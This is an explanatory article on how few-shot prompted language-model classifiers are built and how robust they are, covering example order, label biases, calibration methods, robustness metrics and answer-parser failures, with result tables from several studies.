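# Robustness of text classifiers built by prompting language models with a few examples

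## How a prompt turns a language model into a classifier

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A program might mark a film review as positive or negative, or decide whether a line in a patient's notes reports a symptom or rules one out. Developers have usually trained such programs on thousands of texts labelled by people. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continues whatever text it receives, so a user can instead write a prompt that describes the task, gives a handful of labelled texts and ends with the new text. The user then takes the model's continuation as the label. This setup is called a prompted classifier.

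A prompted classifier needs no training, so it is quick to set up, but every label depends on how the prompt is written. The classifier is robust if its labels stay the same, and stay correct, after a change that should make no difference, such as a typing error in the text or a slightly different wording of the task.

Here is a complete prompt, invented for illustration, that sorts short sentences from clinical notes:

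```
Decide whether the patient has the symptom now.
Answer with one word: present or absent.

Sentence: Burning pain in the left foot since Tuesday.
Label: present

Sentence: Denies fever or chills.
Label: absent

Sentence: The cough she had in March has cleared.
Label:
```

The two lines at the top are the instruction, which states the task and the permitted labels. The two labelled sentences that follow are the examples, also called demonstrations, exemplars or shots. The template is the layout around them, including the field names "Sentence:" and "Label:" and the blank lines, along with the choice of "present" and "absent" as label words, though "yes" and "no" would also have worked. The prompt ends after the last "Label:", so a label word is the natural continuation. The correct label for the final sentence is "absent".

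Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, put the same structure into a formula:

$$\pi(x, D_k) = I \oplus T(x_1, y_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(x_k, y_k) \oplus Q(x)$$

The sign $\oplus$ joins strings end to end. $I$ is the instruction, $D_k$ is the set of $k$ examples, $T$ formats each example text $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, and $Q$ formats the new text $x$ with the label left blank. In the clinical prompt, $k$ is 2. Prompting with a small number of examples is called few-shot, and prompting with only the instruction and the new text ($k = 0$) is called zero-shot.

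Researchers call the use of such examples in-context learning. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model computes). The paper contrasted in-context learning with fine-tuning, which updates the weights on a labelled dataset for one task. In-context learning changes no weights, and the examples affect the output only as part of the input. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. Dwivedi and Soni tend to avoid the word "learning". They say the examples show the model what the texts look like, which labels exist and what form an answer should take.

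### Two ways of reading the answer

Given the clinical prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A further step has to turn these probabilities into "present" or "absent".

One method looks up the label words in the list and picks the more probable. In the notation of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, slightly simplified:

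$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} P(V(y) \mid C, x)$$

$Y$ is the set of labels, $C$ holds the instruction and examples, and $V$ assigns each label the word that stands for it. Defining $V$ involves small choices. GPT-2's vocabulary splits "Negative" into "Neg" and "ative", so Wang and colleagues put a space in front of the word to make it map to a single token. For longer answers, Brown and colleagues compare the average probability per token. On a few datasets they also divide by the answer's probability after a bare "Answer:", which partly offsets a model's tendency to favour a label regardless of the text. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists two more scoring rules. One scores the whole prompt with each label filled in, and the other uses the probability of the text given the label.

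The comparison always produces a label, even when the model gives every label a very low probability. If "present" has a probability of 0.0004 and "absent" 0.0003, the program returns "present", although nearly all the remaining probability is on words that are not labels. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that such decisions can be close to random, because the rule ignores how small the probabilities are.

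The other method lets the model write a reply, and a program called a parser extracts a label from it. The parser used by Pecher and colleagues assigns a label only if it finds exactly one of the label words. Suppose the model correctly answers the clinical prompt with "Absent. The cough is no longer present." Their parser finds both words and returns nothing. A parser that takes the first label word in the reply returns "absent", and one that checks for "present" before it checks for "absent" returns "present". A researcher who sees only the final score cannot tell this kind of parser failure from a mistake by the model.

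The best way to read a model's answer depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models follow instructions too poorly for their free text to be easy to interpret, so researchers rank the probabilities of the options instead. Instruction-tuned models are further trained to carry out requests, and their written answers are usable. For these models, the most probable option and the written answer can also give different labels on the same prompt, which is why *My Answer is C* (2024) argues for inspecting the text directly.

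### How a trained classifier differs

*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) uses the older kind of classifier, which is trained for its task rather than prompted. It learned from 116,368 biomedical articles to recognise study designs such as randomised trials. Given an article's text, with details such as title and keywords, it outputs a probability for each of 61 labels. After training, its weights are fixed and the article is its only input. Users don't have to write a task description, which they could word badly, or parse a free-text reply.

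A prompted classifier's weights are frozen, but the label it assigns depends on the instruction, the template, the examples, their order and the parser, as well as on the text being classified. Eight examples can be ordered in 40,320 ways, all of which give the model the same information.

A trained classifier is not necessarily steadier than a prompted one. Brown and colleagues argued that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can lead a model to exploit accidental regularities in it, and they listed "potential for robustness" among the advantages of giving no examples at all. Ming and colleagues had a similar worry about their own classifier, which they thought may sort articles by topic when it should sort them by method. A prompted classifier avoids training on a narrow dataset, but more parts of its setup can vary.

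The examples could make the classifier more or less reliable. They can clarify what the instruction leaves vague, and they make a usable reply more likely. For instance, a third example could show that a symptom that has cleared counts as absent. But somebody has to choose, label and order the examples, and a poor choice at any of these steps may cause errors in classifying the new text.

### What can change, and who changes it

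Changes to a prompted classifier fall into four kinds, according to the part they affect:

- The text to be classified. "Cough" becomes "cuogh", or a clinician writes "SOB" for shortness of breath.
- The examples. Someone swaps one for another, alters its wording or its label, or puts the same ones in a different order. The same examples often precede every text, so one alteration can reach every prediction.
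- The instruction or template. "Decide whether" becomes "Determine if", or "Label:" becomes "Answer:".
- The reading of the answer. A team moves from probabilities to written replies, or edits its parser.

It is easy to change the instruction or template without noticing. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) describes software libraries that assemble the prompt from label definitions in a programmer's code. Adding an article such as "the" to one of those definitions, or renaming a variable, therefore changes the prompt.

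In a robustness test, a change to the input counts as a perturbation only if the correct label stays the same. Replacing "denies" with "reports" in the second example sentence reverses its meaning, so a good classifier should change its answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, tests separately whether classifiers change their answers when they should, under the name equivariance. This test is useful because a classifier that answered "absent" to every input would never change its answer, and would therefore look perfectly robust if tested only on perturbations.

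Any of the four parts can change by accident or because somebody wants a wrong label, and the two cases need different tests. Tests for accidents need changes like those that occur in practice. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses natural, fairly mild ones, such as capitalisation and common misspellings, and scores a model on its worst result across the versions of each text. An attacker tries one change after another, watches the output and keeps whatever brings him closer to a wrong label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows each word of a film review to be replaced by a few similar words. The median review then has $10^{31}$ possible versions, and a classifier that handles everyday typing errors may still fail on one of them.

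### Measuring the effect

Suppose a prompted classifier assigns one of two labels to each of 100 texts and gets 80 right. After someone rewords the instruction, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right.

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

**Accuracy drop** is accuracy before the change minus accuracy after it, here 80% − 80% = 0. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, allows it to be expressed as an absolute or a percentage difference. The two are easy to confuse, since a fall from 80% to 72% is an absolute difference of 8 percentage points but a percentage difference of 10%.

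**Flip rate** is the share of texts whose predicted label changes, whether or not it was correct. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, write it as

$$\text{Flip} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(p_i) \neq f(p_i')]$$

where $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the prompt for text $i$ before and after the change, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ. Here 20 of 100 differ, so the flip rate is 20%. With three or more labels a text can also move from one wrong label to another, which counts as a flip and leaves accuracy alone. Nobody needs the correct labels to compute a flip rate, so a team can measure it on live data. It does need to check how often labels change when the prompt stays the same, because many systems choose each next token partly at random.

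**Robust accuracy** is the share of texts that the classifier gets right both before and after the change, which is 70% in this example. Plain accuracy after the change is 80% because it includes the 10 repaired answers. Jia and colleagues use a stricter version of robust accuracy, which counts a text only if the classifier is right on the original and every permitted variant. No one can test $10^{31}$ variants, and an ordinary search may miss failures and give too high a figure, so they compute a guaranteed minimum instead.

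**Attack success rate** applies when the change is deliberate. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of initially correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. If the rewording were an attack, the rate would be 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, because the denominator excludes the 20 texts that were misclassified to begin with. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats one minus this rate (here 87.5%) as an estimate of robustness that holds only for the attacks and test protocol used; a better attack would lower it.

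**Standard deviation over prompts** measures how much accuracy varies across many wordings of a prompt on the same texts. Pecher and colleagues use ten wordings and report the mean with the standard deviation. In the example, both wordings reach 80% accuracy, so the standard deviation is zero. A larger value is ambiguous, because one very poor prompt among nine good ones can produce the same figure as ten that vary moderately.

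Errica and colleagues propose a measure that follows each text across the wordings. For one text, let $p(y)$ be the share of wordings that lead to label $y$, and let $C$ be the number of labels. The text's sensitivity is the normalised entropy

$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_{y} p(y) \ln p(y)$$

which is 0 if every wording gives the same label and 1 if the wordings split evenly over all the labels. With two wordings and two labels, each of the 20 texts that flip scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.2, the same as the flip rate.

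Accuracy stays at 80% throughout because it counts correct answers without recording which texts they belong to. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $r$ go from wrong to right, the number of correct answers falls by $b - r$, while with two labels the number of flips is $b + r$. Two runs at 80% on 100 texts could agree on every text or disagree on as many as 40, if the second run corrected all 20 wrong answers and got 20 previously correct ones wrong. In a hospital that sorts one note per patient, the rewording in the example would give 20 in every 100 patients a different label, 10 of whom had the right one before.

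## Sentiment and news classifiers when the examples are reordered or replaced

Reordering the examples in a prompt can turn a good classifier into one that does little better than guessing. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Calibrate Before Use* with a small version of GPT-3 (2.7 billion weights) that labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences came from SST-2, a common test set with about as many positive as negative texts, so guessing scores about 50%.

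Zhao and colleagues tested ten sets of four prompt examples, each in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

### Three biases towards a label

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three habits of the model, each of which favours a label whatever the text says.

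Majority label bias is a tendency to predict the label that occurs most often among the examples. In the extreme case of a prompt with a single example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. This could make one example worse than none. On DBPedia, a test set of short encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the small model's average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one.

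Recency bias is a tendency to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt. When a sentiment prompt gave three positive examples followed by one negative example, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, although only about half of them were. Recency bias outweighed majority label bias, which would have favoured "positive". Recency bias also explains why order matters when the labels are balanced. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model strongly preferred "negative".

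Common token bias is a model's preference for words that were frequent in its training text. DBPedia has equal numbers of texts in each category, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 label words, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and how often the model predicted it was 0.67. This bias comes from the choice of label words, so it is present even when the prompt has no examples.

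### Correcting the scores with an empty input

Each of the three biases usually raises one label's probability for every text. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave nearly all sentences a high probability of being positive, but gave the truly positive ones an even higher probability. The usual rule, which picks "positive" above 50%, therefore mislabelled many negative sentences. A cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of the validation sentences correctly.

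Finding that cut-off directly takes labelled texts. Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the bias without any, called contextual calibration. Here is how it works on an invented example:

1. Keep the instruction and examples as they are, and put "N/A" where the review would go. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.7 and "positive" 0.3. "N/A" expresses no opinion, so an unbiased classifier would give 0.5 to each.
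2. Put a real review in the same place. Suppose the model now gives "negative" 0.6 and "positive" 0.4. Without calibration, the label is "negative".
3. Divide each probability by the one for "N/A". "Negative" gets 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and "positive" gets 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33.
4. Pick the larger result, which is "positive".

The decision reverses because the review made "positive" more probable than it was for an empty input, and "negative" less probable. With two labels, the division is equivalent to moving the cut-off. In this example, the probability of "positive" now has to exceed 0.3 instead of 0.5.

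In the paper's notation, $\hat{p}$ is the list of label probabilities for the text and $\hat{p}_{cf}$ is the list for the content-free input:

$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{cf})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

Multiplying by $W$ performs the division in step 3. The softmax function then rescales the results to add up to 1 without changing which is largest. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word. The resulting estimate of the bias applies to only one prompt, so a developer who reorders the examples has to measure the bias again.

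Calibration often raised accuracy substantially. On AG News, which sorts news stories into world, sports, business and technology, it raised the accuracy of the full GPT-3 with four examples from 61.0% to 85.9%. The standard deviation over five random sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration did not reduce this variation on every task. On a task that sorts questions by type, the small model's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 38.6%, but so did the standard deviation, from 11.5 points to 13.2.

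In that experiment the examples changed along with their order. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) applied contextual calibration to all possible orders of the examples on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Accuracy rose considerably but still varied widely from prompt to prompt. This is understandable, since calibration can only move the cut-off, and no cut-off can separate positive reviews from negative ones if the model doesn't score the positive ones higher under a given order.

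A developer also needs to see the label probabilities. If a service returns only the word "negative", without the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 behind it, the developer has nothing to divide. Sending "N/A" to such a service would show which label the model favors but not how strongly, so the developer could not tell which "negative" answers to reverse.

### When the subject matter favours a label

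The method assumes that "N/A" is neutral, but *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that it often is not. On sentiment tasks, calibrating with "N/A" biased GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, towards "positive". Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the model's overall results.

A second problem is that a neutral token contains none of the vocabulary of the texts to be classified. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on a nearly balanced dataset of tweets to be labelled "hate" or "neutral". The model preferred neither label when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. These words formed no message, so their typical use alone pushed the model towards "hate". Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. They suggest that it could also affect a classifier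 that uses medical descriptions to decide whether patients are sick or healthy, because ordinary medical vocabulary occurs more often in texts about sick people.

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. The developer pools the words of the unlabelled texts and draws as many as an average text contains. After repeating this 20 times, the developer averages the resulting label probabilities and divides by the average:

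$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{j=1}^{20} P(y \mid r_j, C), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar{P}(y \mid C)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the $j$-th random text, $x$ is the text to classify and $C$ is the set of examples before it. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.95 to "hate" and 0.05 to "neutral" for the random texts, and 0.9 and 0.1 for a tweet. Dividing the tweet's probabilities by those for the random texts gives about 0.95 for "hate" and 2 for "neutral", so the classifier labels the tweet neutral.

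Fei and colleagues scored their classifiers with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per label and averages these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On three Twitter tasks with strong domain-label bias, GPT-3 with eight examples scored 47.4 uncalibrated, 49.8 after contextual calibration and 61.8 after domain-context calibration. For GPT-J, contextual calibration lowered the score from 50.8 to 48.4, while domain-context calibration raised it to 64.2.

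Both methods aim to give every label the same score on a text without content. That suits test sets in which the labels are equally common. If only 2 in 100 clinical notes report a symptom, a bias towards "absent" is partly justified, and removing it could produce false positives.

Neither correction worked consistently on later models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. They measured how unevenly a model performs across labels by dividing the standard deviation of its per-label accuracy by its overall accuracy. A model that is right on 90% of positive reviews and 50% of negative ones, in equal numbers, scores 20 / 70 = 0.29. The Llama-2 models still scored around 0.4 with eight examples in the prompt. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all and made instruction-tuned models more biased.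 Domain-context calibration helped most with few or no examples, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more.

Reif and Schwartz got better results by estimating the bias from the prompt's own examples, classifying each one with the others as context. Because these examples are real texts from the task, the developer doesn't have to invent a neutral input, but the method still depends on label probabilities.

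### Good orders for one model fail on another

An order that works well on one model may work poorly on a larger model of the same family, so a developer who upgrades may have to choose an order again. Lu and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples on four versions of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. When they ranked the orders by accuracy on each model, the rank correlation between the small and the full GPT-3 was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

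Lu and colleagues looked for a label sequence, such as alternating positive and negative, that worked everywhere, and found none. Adding more examples did not reliably help their models either. However, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that results vary little between orders when a newer model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, is given many examples for classifying texts.

Under most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every text the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick orders without labelled data. They had the model write new texts in the style of the examples, classified these texts under each order, and kept the four orders whose predictions were spread most evenly over the labels. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, average accuracy rose from 66.8% to 81.8%. Choosing the four best orders with the true labels would have given 86.1%. The method relies on the real labels being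 fairly balanced, because if 95% of texts had the same true label, it would reject an order that classified them correctly.

### Order against choice of examples

Developers who want a better prompt usually look for better examples and pay less attention to their order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether this is justified. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The classification tasks included AG News, DBPedia and *New York Times* articles sorted by topic or by location. Each prompt had two examples per label, or 8 for AG News and 28 for DBPedia. In two other tasks, the models had to write worked answers to mathematics problems.

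For each model and task, they chose 10 sets of examples and put each set into 10 orders. To apply the same order to different sets, they first sorted every set by label and then alphabetically, and shuffled the sorted lists in the same 10 ways. This gives a grid of 100 prompts, and they measured the accuracy of each on 500 test texts. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, the two sensitivities are

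$$\text{order} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{std}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,10}), \qquad \text{selection} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{std}(a_{1,j}, \dots, a_{10,j})$$

Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation was 1.97 percentage points when the same examples were reordered and 2.25 points when the examples were replaced but the order was kept. On classification tasks alone, replacing examples had about 9% more effect than reordering them. On AG News, the two effects were almost identical, at 2.73 and 2.75 points.

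GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to selection (1.98). The difference came mainly from AG News, DBPedia and one of the mathematics sets; on the two *New York Times* tasks, selection mattered slightly more. Three of the open models were more sensitive to order than GPT-5 nano in absolute terms, so GPT-5 nano is unusual in the relative size of its two figures.

The similarity of the averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures include effects that don't belong to order or selection alone. For instance, an example may be harmful only in last place, which makes accuracy vary both along the rows of the grid and down its columns. Chance in the test texts also adds variation to both. Suppose two orders are equally good in general, but on 50 of the 500 texts exactly one of them is right, and which one is random. Their accuracies will typically differ by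 about 7 texts, or 1.4 points. A collection of such orders would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, half of what Li and colleagues measured. These shared effects make the two sensitivities more similar, so the experiment shows that reordering the examples causes about as much variation as replacing them, but not that a good order is worth as much as good examples.

### Two points and forty points

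A standard deviation of 2 points can't be compared directly with the 39 points for GPT-3, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst orders. A standard deviation describes how far a typical order's accuracy lies from the average. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the range over 24 orders is about four times the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 2 points corresponds to a range of about 8. The improvement since GPT-3 is therefore smaller than comparing 2 with 39 would suggest.

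The figures also summarise different things. Zhao and colleagues gave 54.3% and 93.4%, from one model on one task, as an example of how bad the problem can get. Li and colleagues averaged over 15 models and seven tasks, which hides the bad cases. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights had an order sensitivity of only 1.0 point on AG News but 8.8 on DBPedia. In a larger search on DBPedia, its accuracy averaged 32.6% over 128 orders and reached 64.3% with the best one, so gaps of tens of points still occurred in 2025.

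It is fairer to compare standard deviations with each other. Lu and colleagues reported them too, and both studies used AG News:

| Model | Study | Standard deviation on AG News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | Lu and colleagues | 7.3 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | Lu and colleagues | 4.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Lu and colleagues | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5 billion | Li and colleagues | 5.9 |
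| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Li and colleagues | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | Li and colleagues | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | Li and colleagues | 3.8 |

The older experiments varied the sets of examples as well as their order, so small differences in the table mean little. But the full GPT-3 was more stable on this task than GPT-5 nano, and the newer models differ by a factor of eight, so a model's release year is a poor guide to its stability. Stability also depends on the task. The full GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

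### Searching for a good order

Li and colleagues also tested whether labelled data can identify a good order. They scored up to 128 random orders on 1,000 labelled texts and measured the best one on the 500 test texts. They compared its accuracy with that of the order that did best on the test texts themselves, which a real user could not identify. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of that order's accuracy. About 250 labelled texts worked nearly as well as 1,000.

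The benefit of reaching 98% of the best order's accuracy depends on how much the orders differ. For Llama 3 on DBPedia, the search raised accuracy from the 32.6% average to 63.7%, close to the maximum. For Gemma with 7 billion weights on the same task, the average order scored 84.7% and the best 86.2%, so a random order would have reached 98% of the best on average. The search picked an order that scored 83.8%, slightly below the average. A developer can check which situation applies by trying a handful of orders first. Even 250 labelled texts is a lot for a method whose appeal is that it needs only a few, which is why Lu and colleagues had avoided labelled data.

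Li and colleagues conclude that a good order of examples for one dataset is rarely good for another. They tested this on nine models with a single pair of datasets, the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 43.9% with the best order for that dataset, 40.0% with a typical order, and 40.0% with the best order from MATH. On MATH, the best order from GSM8K scored 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for a typical order.

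This failure is weak evidence about sentiment or news classifiers. The mathematics problems have no labels, so using the "same" order meant only sorting each set alphabetically and applying the same shuffle. There is no reason to expect the third problem in one alphabetical list to resemble the third in another. In a classification prompt, the shuffle also fixes the sequence of labels, and a useful sequence might carry over to another task with the same number of labels, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

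### Larger models

Recency bias could be put to use by placing examples of a label that the model tends to miss near the end of the prompt. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues tried this in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (2025) on three open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They ordered the same examples from the most common label to the rarest or the reverse, either grouped by label or alternating between labels, and compared these arrangements with a random order. Averaged over four datasets, the best and worst arrangements differed by 2.7 points for the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, and by 1.0 for the largest.

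One dataset contained tweets labelled by emotion, with "optimism" making up only 9% of the test set. With randomly chosen examples, the smallest model's F1 score on that label was 0.568. Choosing equal numbers of examples for every label raised it to 0.618, and also putting the optimism examples last raised it to 0.633, so most of the gain came from including the rare label more often.

In June 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested how the order of examples affects ten widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task was SST-5, which sorts film-review sentences into five labels from very negative to very positive. Each prompt contained 25 examples, five per label, in one of four orders. Two orders were random, one ran from most negative to most positive, and one ran the other way. A text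 counted as flipped if its label was not the same under all four orders.

The second column below gives the flip rate for 200 test texts, with each model set to choose the most probable token. The last column gives the share of labels that changed when Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt twice with random token sampling.

| Model | Flips when reordered | Flips when repeated unchanged |
|---|---|---|
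| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 6.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute all the flips in the second column to order, arguing that a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer every time. That is not guaranteed for models run on other companies' servers, and Wang and colleagues sent their requests through a service that could pass them to different providers. They measured how much answers varied between repeated runs only under the random setting, and compared that variation only with the effect of reversing the numbers that stand for the labels. The gap between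 the columns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick is large enough that order very probably matters, but the data for Qwen3.7-Plus are not enough to separate the effect of order from variation between runs.

These flip rates are not comparable with the standard deviations from Li and colleagues. Each text was classified under four orders, so its label had three chances to change, and with five graded labels it is easy to slip from "negative" to "very negative". In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Wang and colleagues merged the five labels into two, and the flip rates between a random order and the two sorted ones fell by 47 and 36 percentage points. A flip rate of 18% on SST-5 therefore does not mean that GPT-5.4 would change 18% of its answers on a positive-or-negative task. The flip rate also does not measure how much accuracy changed.

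Putting all 25 examples after the text to be classified, instead of before it, cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 points.

Wang and colleagues also tried contextual calibration on Qwen3-8B, whose probabilities they could read. It lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and reversing the label numbers flipped 3.3 points more of the predictions than it did without calibration. They did not measure its effect on flips from reordered examples. Combining the predictions from several orders is simpler and needs only the written labels, so it would work with any commercial model. It lowered accuracy on Qwen3-8B by 0.4 points, but Wang and colleagues give no flip rate for the combined predictions.

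## Five models sorting news with zero to eight examples

Adding one example to a prompt can make one model classify text better and another worse. In July 2026, Dwivedi and Soni gave five models the same 200 articles from AG News, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 examples in the prompt. The instruction named the four labels (world, sports, business and science/technology) and ended "Respond with only the category name." The models always chose the most probable next token and could write at most 20 tokens.

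The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

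Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, did badly without examples, well with one to five, and badly again with eight. Without examples, the larger Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of all five models, but its score fell by 0.27 when the prompt contained two.

Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini changed much less, and their gains may be due to chance. If the number of examples made no difference, a gain as large as Gemini's 0.036 would still occur in about 23% of such experiments, and one as large as GPT-4o-mini's 0.052 in about 12%. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles. They don't report flip rates, so Gemini's labels may have changed more than its score did.

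### The number of examples or the choice of examples

Dwivedi and Soni sort the models into four types by how they respond to more examples. Three of the types contain a single model, and the prompts differed in more than the number of examples.

A prompt with fewer than four examples can't show all four labels. With one example, the prompt shows one label in use and only names the other three in the instruction. Llama 3.3 70B scored worst with two examples and partly recovered with five, enough to cover every label. This is consistent with missing labels having lowered its scores, though Llama 3.1 8B scored very well with one or two examples. Scores for each label at each prompt length would help settle this, but Dwivedi and Soni report only each label's average over all six lengths.

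Even when the examples include every label, they can make a classifier worse at recognising a kind of text they leave out. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) had Mistral 7B, a small open model, separate illicit promotion from harmless posts. With no examples, it recognised 72.6% of the posts in their "advertisement" category, which covers practices such as manipulating search results. With 64 examples that included a few such posts, it recognised 91.8%. With 64 examples that covered other kinds of illicit post but not this one, it recognised only 62.7%.

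The order of the examples is another possible cause. Dwivedi and Soni grouped them by label, so a prompt with eight examples ended with two of the same label, which recency bias may have favoured. They also used only one selection of examples for each prompt length, so their confidence intervals account for variation in the articles but not in the examples. Llama 4 Scout's score falls to 0.695 with one example, rises to 0.820 with two and falls again with three, although the abstract describes a steady decline. This pattern is easier to explain by particular examples that helped or hurt than by the number of examples.

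Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight examples made the prompt too long for Llama 3.1 8B to handle. This is unlikely, since the model accepts 128,000 tokens and eight AG News items come to a few hundred words. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) got their best results from the same model with 10 to 20 examples when it sorted software requirements into two classes. The cause is more likely something about this particular eight-example prompt. The poor score without examples is also unexplained. Dwivedi and Soni think the model could sort the news but needed examples to learn the answer format, yet they don't report how many of its replies their parser failed to read.

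### How a parser fault can look like a loss of ability

Suppose a model sorts 180 of 200 articles correctly and always replies with only the label. With examples added to the prompt, it still sorts 180 correctly but writes half of its replies as full sentences. A parser that accepts only a bare label now finds about 90 correct answers, so measured accuracy drops from 90% to 45%. Examples can also raise the score without improving the sorting, if they make a model that was replying in full sentences reply with only the label.

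Dwivedi and Soni report a fault of this kind for Llama 3.3 70B. They scored its replies with one parser, noticed that many were unreadable, and scored them again with a second parser:

| Examples | Unreadable, first parser | F1, first parser | Unreadable, second parser | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0% | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0% | 0.635 |
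| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0% | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 2% | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 2% | 0.781 |

With five examples, changing the parser raises the score by 0.53, leaving it 0.12 lower than with no examples. A researcher who used only the first parser would have concluded that five examples ruin the model's performance.

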